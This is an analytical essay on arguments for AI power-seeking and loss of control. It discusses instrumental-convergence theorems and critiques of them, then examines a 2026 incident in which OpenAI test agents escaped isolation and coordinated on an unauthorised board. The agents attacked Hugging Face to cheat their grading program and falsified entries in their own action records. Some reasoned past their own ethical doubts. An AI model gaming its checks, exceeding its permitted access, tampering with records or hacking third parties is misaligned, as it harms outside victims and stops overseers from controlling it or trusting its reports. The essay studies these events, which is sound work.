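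Researchers have found many small cases of misalignment. One agent, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Stuart Russell imagines a large case, in which a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments.

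Thorstad replies that the real examples come from very simple systems, and that a system trained on most of human knowledge would understand what people meant. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is a good answer to the idea that a capable machine would take its instructions too literally, but it is weaker evidence about how such a machine would act, because a system that gives the right answer in a conversation may still do something else in the middle of a long and frustrating task.

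Thorstad may also be asking for too much. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in harmful ways, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns a wide range of agents. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents could have a serious problem if a few per cent of them behaved badly. But someone who relies on this point can no longer argue from the claim that power is useful to almost any agent, and has to explain why those few would go wrong.

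### Counting the reasons to stay switched on

The other defence is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that, for most sets of values an agent might have, the best plan keeps its options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose between outcomes A and B. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B. Shutdown has the highest value in two of them, so the agent stays on in the other four. If staying on led to 99 different outcomes, shutdown would have the highest value in only 1 per cent of the possible orders. The theorems also cover sequences of choices and uncertainty about values, but they rely on the same kind of counting.

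Thorstad makes three objections. The first is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues define power as being well placed to achieve whatever goals one has, so by their definition the whale-protecting system gains power when somebody gives it a boat. They conjecture that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but offer little argument for it. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, has argued that disempowering people might even reduce a system's options, since it would have fewer agents to deal with.

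Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment he calls the Dreamland Problem. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with an enormous network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If staying awake offers 99 outcomes and Dreamland offers 9,900, Dreamland comes top in 99 per cent of the orders. By the same counting as before, nearly every agent would choose to count sheep for ever. If this result holds, there is an easy way to make AI safe. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would see through the trick, because all those states are much the same, concedes that we can learn little about an agent's preferences by counting states, which is how the original argument concluded that agents would avoid shutdown.

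Thorstad's last objection is that an agent's values aren't assigned at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but this doesn't mean he is lucky not to be one. His upbringing and his capacity for moral learning explain his values, and the number of crimes he might commit has no effect on them. In the same way, training shapes what an AI system values. This is the most damaging objection, because it shows that the theorems aren't enough without the second premise. If training reliably gives systems the values people intend, it doesn't matter that most other values would favour staying switched on. That fact is more worrying if training is unreliable, though it still can't show which mistakes are likely.

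### What survives of the argument

The best reply is the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which answers an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney imagines an agent whose goals we know nothing about, so that any set of values is as likely as the same values in a different order. He proves that such an agent is at least as likely to choose a position that lets it bring about a wider range of results as one that allows a narrower range. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he doesn't assume that the agent collects rewards over time, so his result is more general. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains a "grain of truth".

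Tarsney also proves that it often predicts nothing, because many options can't be ranked by how much power they give. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors, with four possible outcomes. Behind the left door, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Behind the right door, it can raise one outcome's probability to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each.

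| What the agent wants | Chance of getting it, left door | Chance of getting it, right door |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please goes through the left door and one that is hard to please goes through the right, so we can't say which an agent would choose unless we know which kind it is.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power would let an agent have whatever it wants most, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore much more useful for predicting the behavior of systems with a good chance of controlling almost everything than of systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and grabbing power is risky.

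This rescues part of the third premise, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection about shuffled values. Tarsney acknowledges that he has given no reason to think real systems' goals would be close to random, and he is unsure how hard it will be to give them good ones. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad has found faults in two arguments but has not tried to prove that AI systems would not seek power.

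### How much could a system do by thinking?

If Tarsney is right, the physical and social limits on AI would make a system easier to stop and also give it less reason to seek power. Mueller discusses these limits under his third fallacy, and thinks it unrealistic that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. For example, a system might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but it would still need a factory, permission and patients, and more computing would not make the patients respond sooner.

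This is a good reason to distrust stories in which a machine can do anything because it is intelligent. But the fourth premise doesn't require a machine that powerful. People could fail to stop a system with quite limited powers if it had spread to enough computers, or if a government relied on it too heavily to switch it off.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues set out the physical limits in more detail. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, then consider the ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands, because people supply its energy, chips and networks, it can't physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate depends on what people choose to build.

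Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligent system to preserve humanity because it would recognise that it depends on people, much as people depend on the plants that make oxygen. To do without people, it would need automated mines, ships, power stations and chip factories. Building these would take a long time because robots improve much more slowly than software, and each major step would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction would be a quicker route, but governments would have to build those weapons first, and Richards and colleagues want everyone to oppose that with or without superintelligence.

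The argument that AI systems depend on people is a stronger objection to predictions of extinction than to predictions of loss of control. A dictator also can't run a country without people, which gives him a reason to keep them alive but not to obey them. If AI systems permanently ran the world's institutions and kept humanity as a workforce, that would be an existential catastrophe under most definitions.

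The argument from checkpoints depends on how independent the checkpoints are. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five and that people have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the danger and acting at each one. If the checkpoints are independent, the chance that people fail at all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But a single cause might make people fail at every checkpoint, for example if the same few companies profit from each step towards automation, or if all the inspectors rely on the same monitoring software. The chance of failing at all five could then be close to 10 per cent.

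Richards and colleagues consider that a system might manipulate people into building what it needs. They recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation and developing tools against it, as companies already do against phishing emails. That would help, but it doesn't address the likelier case, in which people build more data centres and power stations without being tricked, because doing so is profitable. Later events also weaken one of their arguments. They guessed that most AI researchers would not want to stop AI research or see governments control it tightly, and inferred that these researchers didn't really believe in the danger. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government for a way to slow AI down.

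### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but many found ways to communicate, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

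Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. OpenAI did not pay METR for this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. This table combines their dates with those of the two companies' announcements.

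| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents begin using unauthorised message boards during training |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI system |
| 8 July | An agent sets up the main message board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
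| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents' purpose was surprisingly petty. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated program they thought would mark their work, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour classified 97 as wanting to learn about the marking program or get access to it.

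### What the incident adds to each premise

The second premise, about unintended aims, has the most support. Nobody at OpenAI wanted hundreds of agents to spend days trying to deceive a marking program. The aim grew out of the assigned task, since an agent that can't solve a problem can still try to get the marks for solving it. This behavior was also on a much larger scale than the earlier examples of buckets and keys.

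The agents' written reasoning also counts against Thorstad's reply about moral understanding. They often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely limited what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Understanding a rule was evidently not enough to make the agents follow it. They did have some scruples, as Thorstad would expect. When an agent with access to a stolen email account asked the others whether it might write to a researcher for access to some data, another agent vetoed the idea as a form of manipulation, and the first one obeyed. But very few people who were willing to hack a company would object to sending a polite email.

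The evidence on the third premise is mixed. The agents did collect passwords and other credentials, take over computers, and work on ways to alter the records of their own actions. At least a fifth of them expressed interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 per cent of the records contained falsified entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, because agents with hundreds of different tasks pursued the same things.

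But the agents showed little sign of a lasting drive for power. When one leading coordinator learned that Hugging Face's computers probably had no connection with its task, it seemed to lose interest in them. When access ended on 13 July, one of the remaining agents wrote that it would wait. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the tampering was always meant to fool the marking program, and agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people. The investigators caution that they could have missed better-hidden deception, and their remit did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse.

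Some agents even volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One reasoned that its prospects were already close to nothing, so sacrifice was "rational". Others passed their notes to newcomers as their time ran out. This behavior can fit instrumental convergence even though the agents weren't preserving themselves, since staying on is useful only to an agent whose goal requires it. If a group can pursue an aim while its members come and go, switching off one agent achieves less than the simple coffee machine example suggests.

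On the fourth premise, the agents fell far short of an irreversible loss of control. They ran on computers that OpenAI owned, and their part in the attack was over within days. Nothing they did brings automated mines or chip factories closer, so the attack doesn't weaken Richards and colleagues' argument about physical limits. The way it ended is less reassuring, because Wijk and colleagues think some unexpected outside process probably stopped most of the agents on 12 July, and it is unclear whether anyone meant to stop them. A later group of agents found the same message board after 13 July and started using it. The attack also moved from a first discovery in the early morning to control of some of Hugging Face's servers in the afternoon, much faster than the checkpoints Richards and colleagues had in mind.

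The records of the incident were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators caught it making mistakes and said they could not rule out that it had misled them. If people need AI systems to find out what other AI systems have done, oversight is limited by the reliability of the systems reading the records.

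A single incident can't show how common such behaviour is. METR had already collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from tests or invented results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases show that the behaviour isn't unique to one company or test, but the list doesn't show how many runs went well. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so about 8 per cent of runs contained at least one. That rate may not hold in ordinary use. If it did, a company running 10,000 agents would expect about 800 runs with something to investigate.

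### Security failure, negligence or loss of control?

Many commentators have explained the attack without referring to machines seeking power. Some of these explanations are alternatives to the loss-of-control argument, but others can be part of it.

*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. On this reading, OpenAI had a familiar kind of problem, in which a company saw suspicious activity and responded badly. That may well be true, but it is compatible with the fourth premise, that people would fail to stop AI systems in time, because poor monitoring is one way they might fail. The security reading would conflict with the loss-of-control argument only if it also held that ordinary good practice will be enough for much more capable systems, and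 one attack on a badly monitored network can't show whether it will.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments, and failed to act on them. This is a charge of negligence, and it makes people responsible for the attack, as critics of corporate power would expect. It also weakens the argument from checkpoints, because a checkpoint is useless if the people in charge don't act. The charge doesn't depend on malicious intent. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

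Others stress that the agents meant no harm. In late July Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI was "just completing a task" and might not have considered its work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This reading conflicts with films in which machines hate people, but it is consistent with the third premise, which has never required hatred and predicts that a system might do damage *because* it is completing a task. The suggestion that the AI might not have considered its work cheating is also out of date, since the August investigation found that agents had described their own methods as unintended.

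The most direct competing reading is that OpenAI ran a strange test. The agents' tasks encouraged them to attack software, and many of those tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models ran with reduced safeguards. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with one another in some situations, which might explain why they joined in so readily. If the behaviour appears only under these conditions, it is weak evidence about AI systems in general and gives much less support to the second and third premises. However, impossible tasks are common outside laboratories too. A manager might give an agent an impossible sales target, and an agent that responded by falsifying the accounts would be doing something quite similar.

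OpenAI accepts parts of several readings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. A company may find it convenient to blame its model for part of a breach, but OpenAI also admitted that its training had produced unwanted behaviour more than two months before the attack.

Researchers could find out how much the strange test mattered by giving the same model difficult but possible tasks, restoring the usual safeguards, and seeing whether its agents still cheat and recruit one another. If the agents stopped, the critics who blame the test would have a strong case. Wijk and colleagues could not try this because they had no access to the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either.
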